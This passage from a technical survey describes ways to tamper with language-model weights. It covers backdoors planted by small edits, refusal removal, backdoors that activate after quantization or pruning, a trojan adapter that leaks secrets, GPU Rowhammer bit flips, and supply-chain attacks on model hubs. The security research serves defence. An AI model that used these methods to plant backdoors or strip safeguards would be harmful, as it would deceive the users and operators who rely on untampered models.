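Small edits also have legitimate uses, which an attacker could exploit. In November 2026, researchers had GPT-6 Astra repair Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model that often got stuck in endless reasoning. *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reports that the repair changed 0.016% of the weights and raised accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%.

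Mendoza-Smith then looked for new values for the same 130,188 weights that would keep the repair's benefit and add a backdoor. The resulting model began its answer with a planted phrase on 268 of 283 prompts that contained the trigger and on none of the same prompts without it. It scored 50.5% on the mathematics problems, compared with 51.5% in the same tests for the repair without a backdoor. Three rebuilds from scratch gave similar results and cost about $9 each.

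Someone who commissioned the repair and checked that it was small and worked would have found nothing wrong. This attacker also doesn't need to break in, because the recipient applies the edit.

### Earlier edits to facts, prompts and refusals

These experiments build on methods that needed more human expertise. The 2022 paper behind the GPT-J example introduced ROME ("rank-one model editing") as a way to study and correct the facts stored in models. Its best-known edit changed a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. To use ROME, a person has to choose the layer, collect statistics about typical keys and run a short optimisation to find the new value.

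In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin used this kind of edit to plant a falsehood in GPT-J. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the edited model gave Yuri Gagarin as the first person to land on the Moon. Huynh and Hardouin found that standard benchmarks didn't reveal the change, and they uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name that resembled the original publisher's. Huynh later described it as essentially the original model except for the Moon landing fact.

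PoisonGPT has no trigger, so anyone who asks the relevant question gets the false answer. It shows that a model with a planted falsehood can pass general tests, but those tests rarely cover it. Passing them is weak evidence about whether the edit affected related knowledge.

BadEdit (2024) added the trigger. Because a trigger has to work in sentences about anything, while a fact has only one subject, BadEdit fits the correction to many keys that contain the trigger, along with ordinary examples that the edit should leave unchanged. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports high success with little loss on ordinary tasks, in models from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2 13B. It also notes that most of the tests involved classification, single facts and the sentiment of replies, which are much simpler than the behaviour of an agent.

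*Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton and colleagues, 2024) describes edits that set a model's response to a single prompt chosen by the attacker, without any gradient calculations. Such a backdoor is very hard to trigger by accident, but it is useless unless the attacker can get that exact prompt to the model.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that chat models represent the decision to refuse largely along one direction in their running state. They suppressed refusals by removing that direction from the output of every matrix that writes to the state. In the two-by-two example, removing the direction (0, 1) would set the second row to zero. The edit is a rank-one change to each matrix, so it takes few numbers to describe, but it alters a large share of the model's parameters.

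Like the bit flips described earlier, such an edit removes refusals for everyone. Later methods remove them only when a trigger is present. Early versions of these methods often failed because they only taught the model to begin its answer with a word such as "Sure", and it then went back to refusing. *DualEdit* (2025) addresses this by making agreement more likely and refusal less likely. Average performance on ordinary benchmarks fell by less than 1.48%. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) instead builds a push away from refusal into the weights and keeps it nearly at right angles to the keys of ordinary prompts.

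In another early demonstration, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025), the blogger sshh retrained only the first of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The retrained layer processed the model's instructions as if they also contained an order to insert a malicious script into web pages. Training used fewer than 100 example prompts and took 30 minutes on one GPU. A version for fraud detection classified any email from the blogger's own domain as safe. The post shows examples but no benchmark scores, so its claim that the model otherwise behaves the same is hard to judge.

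### Changes that appear only after conversion

An attacker can also exploit the rounding in quantization. If the permitted values are 0.01 apart, every parameter between 0.235 and 0.245 becomes 0.24, so many different full-precision models become the same quantized model.

In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues used the rounding in quantization to hide a bad behaviour. They first trained a model to misbehave and worked out how far each weight could move without being rounded differently. They then trained the bad behaviour out while keeping every weight within its limits. The full-precision model looked harmless, but quantizing it brought the bad behaviour back.

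In one test, the planted behaviour was writing insecure code. After the attack, the full-precision version of StarCoder-3b, a programming model, wrote secure code in 82.6% of test cases, up from 70.5% before the attack. A common 8-bit conversion reduced this to 2.8%. For Phi-2, the conversion reduced the rate from 98.0% to 18.5%. The attack also lowered the full-precision Phi-2's MMLU score by about three points, which few users would notice. These tests covered only the four kinds of security flaw that the researchers had trained on.

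This attack trains much of the model twice, so the edit is small only in how far each weight finally moves. It is useful to an attacker because an honest user completes it by converting the file. If the user tests the model only before converting it, the tests don't cover the version they will run. However, the attacker has to guess which conversion method the user will choose. The experiments covered three methods that users can apply while loading a model, but not slower ones that need sample data.

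Pruning, which removes weights to save memory, creates a similar opening. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2026) estimated which weights pruning software would remove. They put the bad behaviour in weights likely to be kept and cancelled it out with weights likely to be removed. Pruning with any of the three methods in vLLM, a popular program for running models, removed the cancelling weights. Across five models, the pruned versions then answered harmful requests in up to 95.7% of tests and inserted the attacker's chosen content in up to 99.5%. *Dormant Backdoor*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, extends the idea to fine-tuning, so that the user's own training becomes part of the attack.

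### Adapters and ordinary fine-tuning

An attacker can also plant a behaviour by training an adapter. Tanveer points out that a separate adapter is easier to inspect and remove than a change to the base weights. This advantage disappears once someone merges the adapter into the model and uploads the result.

The clearest recent example is *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), by Haryati and Zychlinski of the security company JFrog. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with a rank-32 adapter rather than editing a few chosen weights. Whenever the model had access to a command line, it used its first reply to read a secret key from its environment and send it out, hidden in requests to look up internet addresses, and then answered the user normally. This worked even in a sandbox that blocked all other network traffic.

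The planted behaviour needed no trigger phrase and was more flexible than the fixed command in the Microsoft experiment. It worked in all five tool formats used in training and with differently worded instructions. It also occurred in all 20 trials in which the system prompt told the model not to do it. Someone who tried out the model in a plain chat with no command line would have seen no sign of it.

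### What a small edit gains over fine-tuning

For models of around 7 billion parameters, neither weight editing nor fine-tuning costs enough to deter anyone. Papers on weight editing often present it as the cheap alternative to fine-tuning, which Synacktiv, a French security company, calls expensive and "a blunt tool" for planting backdoors. The cost argument was stronger a few years ago. Training the JFrog adapter took about three hours on one Apple M2 Max, a chip for personal computers. Haryati and Zychlinski also cite a similar fine-tune of a 7-billion-parameter model that cost less than $50.

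The gap would be larger for a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Fine-tuning it takes a cluster of GPUs, whereas an attacker editing it might only need to run it and alter a few matrices. But the largest model attacked in these experiments, Gemma 4 31B in the Microsoft study, is far smaller.

Wang, Lu and Li provide the most direct comparison, because they planted the same backdoor in the same small model by both methods. With either method, the model labelled every news article that ended with the word "flag" as sport.

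| | Small edit | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Weights changed (Wang, Lu and Li) | 0.02% to 0.11% | 96.7% to 99.8% |
| Accuracy lost on ordinary articles (Wang, Lu and Li) | 0.2 to 0.3 points | 0.5 to 0.8 points |
| Reported cost | $1.74 (Liu and colleagues) to just under $30 (Dabholkar and colleagues) | Three hours on a personal computer (Haryati and Zychlinski) |
| After more training on clean data | BadEdit's backdoors survived | 99% success after one pass (*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*) |
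| After rounding to 4 bits | Marker lost in every test (Tanveer) | Can be designed to appear only then (Egashira and colleagues) |

The edits did less damage to ordinary accuracy, but only by half a percentage point at most. Changing fewer weights doesn't guarantee less damage. When the same researchers had AI editors backdoor an image classifier, the successful edit that changed the fewest weights, about 30,000, cut the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 69%. An edit that changed nearly three times as many weights left accuracy above 90%.

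Further training does not dependably remove either kind of backdoor. According to the survey that describes BadEdit, ordinary fine-tuning easily overwrites backdoors planted with poisoned data. But in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the attack still worked 99% of the time after one round of clean fine-tuning on 17 backdoored models. One round may be too little to settle the question, though many users would probably do no more.

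Quantization looks like a bigger problem for small edits. Tanveer rounded six edited models to 4 bits and none still produced the marker, although only three had reliably produced it beforehand. The rounding was also cruder than in the formats people use, because it applied one scale to each matrix instead of one to each small block. An attacker who expects conversion can also plan for it. Mendoza-Smith rounded the weights to bfloat16 during the later stages of the search so that the backdoor would still work in the delivered file.

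Concealment therefore remains the main reason to keep an edit small. It matters most to someone tampering with a checkpoint that other people already trust. An attacker who publishes a new model under their own name has less need for concealment, since users expect a fine-tune to differ from its base model, and may prefer ordinary training, which can produce more flexible behaviour. A small edit may even be more conspicuous to a user who can compare the weights with the original. Zeng and colleagues note that fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while their backdoor changes a few of them by a lot.

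## Experiments on corrupting weights in GPU memory

In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto became the first to flip bits in the memory of an NVIDIA GPU, but they found only eight they could flip. By 2026, the same laboratory was finding hundreds of thousands per gigabyte, and several teams had shown that one well-placed flip can let an attacker take control of the whole machine and rewrite any weight. So far, these attacks work only on some workstation and consumer cards, and the attacker first has to run a program on the same GPU.

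### How Rowhammer and ECC work

GPU memory stores each bit as electrical charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory has to keep refreshing every row of cells. On NVIDIA's RTX A6000, the workstation card in most of these experiments, one full round of refreshing takes about 23 milliseconds.

To read a cell, the memory activates the whole row that contains it, which slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. If a program activates a row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose or gain enough charge for its bit to flip. The program only needs to read its own memory very fast, so the usual barriers that stop it from writing to another program's memory don't prevent the flip.

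Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) found in *GPUHammer* that the weakest cells in an A6000 flipped after about 12,300 activations of a neighbouring row. Their program could make about 393,000 activations per refresh round in one bank, a section of a memory chip. However, the memory has a built-in defence that tracks up to 16 busy rows per bank and refreshes their neighbours early. To overload it with decoys, the program had to spread its activations over as many as 24 rows. That left about 16,400 for each row, only about a third more than the weakest cells needed to flip.

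Most memory cells never flip, but those that do tend to flip repeatedly. An attacker can therefore map the weak cells in advance, using only their own program's memory, and later try to get someone else's data stored in them.

ECC is the main defence that an owner can switch on. NVIDIA doesn't publish its design, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred from experiments in *GPUThor* that the A6000 stores 8 check bits for every 128 bits of data, enough to repair one wrong bit and to detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error elsewhere, in which case the hardware flips a fourth bit that was correct and counts the error as corrected. ECC takes up about 6% of the memory, slows some programs by up to 10%, and is off by default on the A6000.

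### From eight flips to hundreds of thousands

In the GPUHammer experiments, Lin and colleagues spent about 30 hours on each of four memory banks and found eight bits they could flip. They tried four of these flips on five image-recognition models stored at 16 bits per weight. Two hit the top exponent bit, where a flip makes a small weight enormous, and cut average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%. The other two hit fraction bits and barely changed accuracy. These are the worst results from trying 50 positions of the model in memory, but for one of the damaging flips, trying eight positions was enough to cut the models' accuracy by more than 99%. The researchers did not test any language models.

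Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards in *GDDRHammer* and flipped bits in 16 of the 17 A6000s among them, so the vulnerability is not limited to one unusually weak card. They also improved the method by attacking each weak row from both sides. On the same card, their method found 758 flippable bits per gigabyte, compared with 22 for the GPUHammer code. Cards of the same model ranged from 233 to 4,051 flippable bits per gigabyte.

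Another team's attack, GeForge, also worked on a consumer card. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that it caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060.

GPUThor produced the largest increase. Earlier attacks activated the decoy rows about as often as the rows that did the damage. Lin and colleagues found a way to concentrate activations on the damaging rows and time them around the memory's defence. They tested four banks on each of four card models, with ECC off.

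| Attack | Card | Flippable bits per GB | One bit in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | 537 million |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 | 477 million |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | 191 million |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | 11 million |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 118,000 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 114,000 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 75,000 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 23,000 |

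Cards of the same model vary so much that the small differences at the top of the table mean little. The jump to GPUThor, however, is far too large to be explained by variation between cards.

### The odds of hitting one required bit

The last column is the number of bits in a gigabyte, about 8.59 billion, divided by the number of those bits that can flip. If a model is loaded at a random place in memory, the chance that a particular bit of it sits on a flippable cell is 1 in that number. The chance is 1 in 537 million at GPUHammer's rate and 1 in 23,000 on the A5000 in the GPUThor tests.

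The odds also depend on which direction a bit must flip, because a given memory cell usually flips only one way. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, 347 of 379 flips turned a 0 into a 1. Flips in this direction help an attacker who wants to make a weight very large, because the top exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2.

An attacker is much more likely to succeed when any one of many bits will do than when the attack needs a particular bit, and much less likely when it needs several particular bits at once. The table below ignores the direction of bit flips and assumes a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, loaded once at a random position in memory.

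| What the attacker needs | At 16 flippable bits per GB | At 377,552 per GB |
|---|---|---|
| One particular bit | 1 in 537 million | 1 in 23,000 |
| Any one of 60 bits | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 380 |
| Five particular bits together | 1 in 4 × 10^43 | 1 in 6 × 10^21 |
| The top exponent bit of any weight | about 15 within reach | about 350,000 within reach |

The second row resembles the search for single bits that make a model collapse, in which up to 62 of the 100 best candidates were each enough. An attacker who relies on luck can probably break a model even at the 2025 rate, since any of about 15 flips would make some weight enormous. Removing refusals by luck is not feasible at either rate, since Coalson and colleagues needed at least five flips to do it.

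Attackers can try more than one random position, though. If each new position took one minute to try, an attacker who needed one particular bit would wait an average of about 16 days at the highest rate and about 1,000 years at the lowest.

An attacker does better still by choosing where the weights sit in memory, because the required weight can then be put on a cell already known to flip. Coalson and colleagues did this on an A6000 where they had found only ten flippable bits. They used two of them, moving the model between flips so that the same two cells corrupted one weight after another. With 19 to 25 flips in each of five language models, they got harmful responses to between 69% and 91% of the test requests. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by 3.3 percentage points on average.

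That experiment turned odds of far less than 1 in 10^43 into a working attack at close to the lowest flip rate in the table. But the attacker's program had to take turns with the model on one GPU. The server also had to use memory-management software that immediately reuses freed memory, and to move the idle model to main memory when the GPU ran short of space. The attacker could reach only weights near the start or end of each layer. Each flip was a single-bit error, which ECC is designed to repair.

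### From one flip to the whole machine

By early April 2026, three teams had shown that an attacker can do much more with a bit flip than corrupt a weight. They targeted page tables, which record the parts of memory each program may use. NVIDIA GPUs store these tables in the same memory as other data. If a flip makes an entry in the attacker's own page table point to another page table, the attacker can edit that second table and give their program access to any part of the GPU's memory.

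The same lists can also point to the computer's main memory. After finding a suitable weak cell, Hu and colleagues needed an average of 63 seconds, over 100 trials, to gain access to all of that memory. GeForge has a similar effect but corrupts a higher level of the lists.

The IOMMU, a component that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, blocks both of those attacks if the owner has switched it on. It stops most attacks in which a device reaches directly into main memory (BleepingComputer, *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*), but it didn't block the third. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used their control of the GPU to send false messages to NVIDIA's driver, the software through which the computer operates the card. The driver acted on the messages without checking them, which gave the researchers full administrator rights.

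An attacker needs only one suitable bit flip to gain the ability to write anywhere in GPU memory, and after that the number of flippable bits no longer limits what they can do to a model. In the GPUBreach experiments, 9 of the 34 flips were in usable positions. Hu and colleagues used a different method and could use 9.2% of their flips. An A6000 has 48 gigabytes of memory, so even at GPUHammer's rate it would contain about 770 flippable bits. If 9.2% of them were usable, the attacker would have about 70 to choose from.

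After that, the attacker can set any weight to any value. They can make small edits that plant backdoors, such as rewriting seven neurons to make the model issue a chosen command, which would be infeasible one bit flip at a time. They can also make a rank-one edit that changes 67 million entries.

The attacker can also read the weights, even those of a model that a company has fine-tuned privately. In the GPUBreach experiments, Lin and colleagues copied language models of about 16 gigabytes out of GPU memory in roughly 90 seconds each. They used the copies only to identify each model's family, but an attacker could use them to prepare an edit that fits the model exactly.

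None of the four takeover papers, including GPUThor, describes planting a backdoor in a language model this way. GPUBreach has the closest demonstration, which changed a single instruction of NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication software in GPU memory. The accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. The models' weights were unchanged, so no check of the weights would have detected the attack. Overwriting weights with chosen values needs the same access as overwriting that instruction, so it should also work.

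An attacker with administrator rights could also change any copy of the checkpoint that the server can write to, and reloading that copy wouldn't remove the change. But a criminal with those rights would probably earn more by stealing passwords or selling the model.

### What happens with ECC on

Until GPUThor, enabling ECC stopped the known GPU attacks because they produced isolated bit flips. GPUThor flips bits often enough that two or three sometimes fall within the same 128 bits.

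Lin and colleagues tested this on their own A6000, spending about a day on each of four banks. They caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair, or about one an hour. Each such error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. If recovery takes 18 minutes, as one study of cloud systems suggests, an attacker could keep the machine out of service for about five and a half hours a day. These outages would hurt an operator but leave no altered model in service.

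The researchers also gained administrator rights with ECC on, in two ways. The first used a triple flip that ECC miscorrected without stopping anything. It worked even with the IOMMU on, but they found only one such flip in the four banks. The second used double flips, which were much more common, and 26 of the 94 were suitable. The GPU shut down about 10 milliseconds after detecting a double flip, but the attack needed less than one millisecond to give the attacker lasting rights on the host computer. The second method works only with the IOMMU off, which the researchers say is common on computers running Ubuntu, a version of Linux.

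ECC still makes the attack much slower. With ECC off, the GPUThor attack took about a minute on each of the four card models, including the search for a usable flip. With ECC on, finding usable flips took about four days on the A6000, and the final stage took less than two minutes. A patient attacker with steady access to one card can wait four days, but the delay is a problem for someone who rents a share of a card for an hour and may get a different one next time.

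The attack also leaves traces. The card counts the errors it corrects, and it replaces a row with a spare after an error it can't correct. An administrator who watched for sudden increases in corrected errors or row replacements could notice the attack during those four days. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a triple flip doesn't trigger a replacement.

The evidence for takeover with ECC on comes from a single card with one user. In the tests with ECC off, the A5000 had far more double flips and the only triple flips, but the cloud provider that owned it gave the researchers no way to switch ECC on. They estimate that with ECC on, the card would have crashed about every 20 minutes.

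### Which machines are exposed

An attacker has to run their own program on the target GPU, though it needs no special privileges. Sending prompts to a chatbot isn't enough. The attacker might rent part of the GPU, have an ordinary account on a shared workstation, or get someone to install a malicious program.

Whether strangers share a card depends on how a cloud divides its GPUs:

- **One customer per card.** No other customer's program is on the GPU, so an outsider has to get in some other way.
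- **Time-slicing.** Several customers' programs take turns, often for a quarter of a second each, and their data can stay in memory between turns. Google's Kubernetes service, which runs customers' programs in isolated containers, offers this. The GPUHammer and Coalson experiments both assumed it.
- **Running side by side.** NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets programs use one GPU at the same time. GPUBreach works there too.
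- **Separate partitions.** NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer a separate section of the memory. This blocks GPUHammer's method of corrupting a neighbour's weights, but Lin and colleagues list its effect on GPUBreach as unknown.

The type of memory matters at least as much. Flips succeeded on the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, four cards from NVIDIA's 2020 Ampere generation that use GDDR6, a kind of memory common in workstation and gaming cards. But the GPUThor method produced no flips on the A10, L4 or L40, three server cards that also use GDDR6, or on the workstation cards of the next generation, Ada. It also failed on the RTX 4090, a gaming card with the related GDDR6X.

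The largest models usually run on data-centre GPUs with HBM, a faster kind of memory built from stacked chips. The GPUHammer tests found no flips in an A100 (HBM2e), and the GPUThor tests found none in an A30 (HBM2). But researchers with specialised test equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 chips outside a GPU, with about 20,000 activations, so these results don't show that HBM is immune. The newer HBM3, in GPUs such as the H100, and GDDR7, in gaming cards such as the RTX 5090, have ECC built into the memory chips. Built-in ECC can hide single flips from an attacker, but other researchers have defeated it in DDR5, the main memory of ordinary computers. The GPUHammer, GDDRHammer and GPUThor tests covered neither HBM3 nor GDDR7.

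Failed attempts are weak evidence that a card is safe, because later methods may succeed. In little more than a year, better methods raised the number of flippable bits on the A6000 about 7,000-fold. NVIDIA's security notice suggests that several generations may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell, which run many of the largest models.

The realistic targets today are small and medium-sized open-weight models on workstations and cheaper cloud servers, because these are the models likely to run on the vulnerable cards. A model with 70 billion parameters fits on one A6000 at 4 bits per weight. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would fill about 30 A6000s at the same precision, so an operator would more likely run it on data-centre GPUs.

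### How NVIDIA and the clouds responded

The Toronto researchers told NVIDIA about GPUHammer in January 2025, and later told Amazon, Microsoft and Google. NVIDIA confirmed the problem and published a notice in July recommending ECC. It repeated this advice when Hu and colleagues reported GDDRHammer. The Toronto team reported GPUBreach in November 2025, and NVIDIA said it might update the notice. In April 2026 the team reported GPUThor, which undermines the advice to use ECC. NVIDIA asked them to keep GPUThor confidential until August 25, when the company planned to publish a new notice.

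Some cloud providers haven't followed the advice. Lin and colleagues found two unnamed providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. This leaves some customers open to the earlier, easier attacks as well as to GPUThor.

Google paid the GPUBreach team a reward of $600, which shows that it accepted the report as valid. But the amount is a poor measure of how dangerous the attack is or how likely anyone is to use it. It may be small because few of Google's customers share vulnerable cards, or only because Google's programme pays little for faults in other companies' products, in this case memory chips and drivers. The amount also doesn't indicate how much a criminal or a state would pay to control someone else's server.

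## Tests of the routes that carry weights from publisher to user

An attacker who can change the model file before the server loads it doesn't need to run a program on the target's GPU. Security researchers have looked for ways to change the file at each stage between the publisher's account and the hosting platform. They usually stopped once they had gained access or run their own program, so few of their tests involved edited weights. The same access would often have let them edit the weights.

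### The publisher's account

An access token is a string of characters that lets a program use an account without the password. Some tokens only allow downloads, while others also allow changes. Developers sometimes publish code with their tokens still in it.

In November 2023, researchers at Lasso Security searched for leaked hub tokens on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. Lanyado (2023) reported 1,681 that still worked in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*. Of these, 655 had write permission, and 77 of those allowed changes to organisations' repositories.

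The organisations included Meta's, which published Llama 2, EleutherAI, which publishes the Pythia models and GPT-J, and BigScience, which publishes Bloom. All three had models with millions of downloads. To prove that the access was real, the Lasso team created a repository called "test" in Meta's Llama organisation. They did not change the existing models, but the same permission would have let them upload altered weights.

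A version uploaded with a stolen token would carry the publisher's real name, so users would have no misspelling to notice. Programs that request a model by name normally fetch the newest version, so they would download the altered one. The publisher could spot the change in the repository's public history, but the history shows only that a weights file has changed, not how the change affects the model's behaviour.

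The tokens also gave the Lasso team access to more than 10,000 private models. Read access to a model would help an attacker prepare bit flips or edits for it, but wouldn't let them alter it.

Meta, Google, Microsoft and many others revoked their tokens on the day Lasso told them. By mid-2024, Hugging Face had abolished tokens that belonged to a whole organisation, because it was hard to trace who had used them. The TechTarget journalist Waldman reported that Hugging Face had also expanded its system for finding and cancelling leaked tokens, and planned to replace its older tokens with ones that had narrower permissions.

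Tokens have continued to leak. Truffle Security scanned the hub's public datasets, about 7.6 petabytes, and published the results by August 2026. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey counted 787 live Hugging Face tokens, of which 237 had write access and 70 had administrator rights over an organisation. These numbers are lower than Lasso's, but the two teams searched different places, so leaks have not necessarily become rarer.

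Most of these tokens, about 700, were in code or web pages that someone else had collected as training data, while 63 came from owners who had published their own. Hugging Face scans every upload to a public repository and emails the uploader if it finds a live credential, but it automatically revokes its own tokens only for organisations with Enterprise accounts. Everyone else has to act on the email, and many don't. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian retested an older collection of leaked credentials of all kinds and found that more than 64% still worked.

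These counts are hard to convert into a number of exposed users. Most models on the hub have very few downloads, so most of the 237 write tokens probably give access to models that hardly anyone uses. But Ayrey also found upload tokens that researchers at two AI labs had published by accident, and in 2023 a search of public pages was enough to get access to Llama 2. Neither count shows how many tokens criminals had already found. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their tokens as a precaution after a break-in at the company in July 2026.

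### The name

An attacker without a token can try to get users to download from the wrong account. Huynh and Hardouin tested this with PoisonGPT, the edited copy of GPT-J described earlier. They uploaded it under the name "EleuterAI", which omits the "h" in EleutherAI.

Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reported just over 40 downloads of the altered model before Hugging Face disabled the repository. Huynh told Vice that most of the people who downloaded it probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it. A real attacker might get more downloads by leaving out the fake page's warning that it wasn't the real EleutherAI. But the route depends on users mistyping or misreading a name, as Huynh and Hardouin conceded.

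A fake account can also attract the organisation's own staff. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* notes that attackers can register names that exactly or nearly match a known organisation's. According to PromptRiskDB, a database of attacks on AI systems, a researcher set up false organisation accounts on Hugging Face, and employees of the real organisations asked to join them. The researcher could then replace any model those employees uploaded. This attack is more dangerous than a misspelled name, because colleagues who use the account would think they were downloading their own company's model.

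Abandoned names are a more serious problem, because the user can type the right name and still get the attacker's model. A program identifies a model on Hugging Face by author name and model name. When an author deletes their account, anyone can register the author name and upload a different model at the old address.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes two ways this can happen. If the author deletes the account, programs that use the model stop working, and their owners have a reason to look for a replacement. If the author first transfers the model to another account, for instance after a company takeover, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so nobody has to update their code. If the old account is later deleted and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and the same code downloads the attacker's model.

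Saraf and Balassiano, who work for Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, checked the Hugging Face models offered on Google's Vertex AI and found several whose author accounts no longer existed. Google still marked these models as verified for deployment. They registered one of the account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their server. When they deployed the model from Google's catalogue, the code gave them access to the container it ran in. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

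They also found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to models whose names anyone could claim. They didn't estimate how many people ran those projects. Models from leading publishers are probably less exposed, because those organisations are still active and have little reason to give up their names. The route works better against older, specialised models that some program still downloads automatically.

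Google now searches its catalogue every day for models without an owner and blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano had reported the problem in February 2025. When they published their findings that September, they considered the underlying problem unsolved for anyone who downloads models by name alone.

### Conversion

An attacker may alter a genuine model during conversion to another format. Hugging Face runs a service that converts PyTorch's pickle files to the safetensors format. Anyone can ask it to convert any public model. An official bot then proposes the converted file to the model's owner, who decides whether to accept it.

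To convert a pickle file, the service first had to load it, and loading a pickle file can run code. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) had already listed this weakness in the safetensors project's conversion tool. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes how researchers at the security company HiddenLayer exploited it in the hosted service in early 2024. They submitted a malicious model and got the service to run their code and contact an outside server.

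The machine that ran the conversion also held the bot's token. An attacker who copied the token could have posed as the bot and proposed altered weights to any repository on the site. The HiddenLayer researchers stopped before taking it. In a separate test on their own copy of the set-up, an intruder's changes to the program persisted after a refresh, so an attacker could probably have made the service alter every model it converted from then on.

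The owner of a public model still had to accept the bot's proposal, but many owners trusted it. HiddenLayer looked at the ten most downloaded models from Google and the ten from Microsoft. The models for which the companies had accepted a change from the bot had a total of 16.3 million downloads in the previous month. Google had accepted the bot's conversion of one image model, which had 3.8 million of those downloads, but rejected someone else's proposed change to the model's description page.

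These figures show how many downloads an attack could have reached, not how many altered models anyone received. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in the Google model. But an owner would have struggled to notice tampering, because weights aren't readable by eye. One of the converter's checks compared the sizes of the old and new files, but changing only the values of the weights doesn't change the file size. HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the flaw before publishing but doesn't mention a fix in its account.

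Third-party quantized copies give an attacker a similar opportunity without a break-in, and they are very common. Almost all GGUF conversions of Qwen's models on the hub come from someone other than Qwen.

That comparison counts files, not users, so it doesn't show how often people download a stranger's conversion instead of the publisher's. Use is probably concentrated on a few trusted converters, as it is for models generally. If so, an unknown converter would have the same trouble attracting users as PoisonGPT did. A popular converter's account would be a much better target, because one stolen token could expose users of models from many publishers.

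A careful user could repeat the conversion from the original weights, with the same software and settings, and compare the two files, but they would then have their own copy and no longer need the other person's.

### Loading

A pickle file can also alter a model without containing any altered weights. In June 2024, researchers at Trail of Bits demonstrated Sleepy Pickle, an attack in which the file holds the original model and a small program that changes it in memory as it loads. Their *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* describes a test on GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers used a version of ROME to prepare an edit that made the model generate the claim that drinking bleach cures the flu. The added program applied the edit to a small fraction of the weights and made the file less than 0.1% larger.

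The program can check where it is running before it acts. The version for GPT-2 XL checked the computer's time zone and changed the model only in targeted places, so anyone scanning or testing the model elsewhere would find it normal.

Trail of Bits points out that comparing the stored weights with the original can't reveal the change, because it exists only in memory. Checking the hash of the whole file would still reveal that something had changed, but this check is less useful if the malicious program arrives in another file. Trail of Bits notes that any pickle file loaded alongside the model could alter it, even one that isn't a model.

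The researchers also explain why an attacker who can already run code might still choose to edit weights. Companies often run models in a restricted environment, where malicious code may find no passwords to steal and no way to send data out, but the model's answers still reach users. In two further demonstrations, the researchers altered the code around the model instead of its weights. One version saved users' private data and revealed it when someone entered a secret word, and the other added malicious links to summaries of web pages.

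The main defence for people who still use pickle files is to scan them for suspicious instructions. Hugging Face scans every pickle file on its site, but scanners can only look for patterns their designers anticipated. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) found 22 ways in which five common software libraries end up loading pickle data, and 19 of these got past all four scanners tested. It also found 133 ordinary library functions that an attacker could use to disguise a harmful instruction. The best scanner missed 89% of these functions.

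They reported the gaps to the scanners' makers and received a $6,000 reward, so some of these tricks may no longer work. But a list of forbidden functions is hard to complete, because new software keeps adding functions that can do the same thing. If a function is on neither the safe list nor the dangerous list of Hugging Face's scanner, users have to judge it themselves, and few have the expertise. Even a perfect scanner of this kind would find only malicious code and wouldn't detect an edited weight.

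Avoiding pickle removes much of this risk, but some formats advertised as safer are less safe than promised. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run code. Some bypassed the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular library for building neural networks. Keras saves a description of the whole model as well as its weights, and the software has to turn that description back into a working program. A safetensors file has no such description, so an attacker has much less to exploit.

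The same researchers surveyed people who work with machine learning and found that labels such as "safe mode" made them more trusting. Protection also varies between hubs. Hugging Face uses several scanners, including two from outside security companies, while Kaggle, a Google-owned site that also distributes models, doesn't publicly document any scanning for malicious pickle files.

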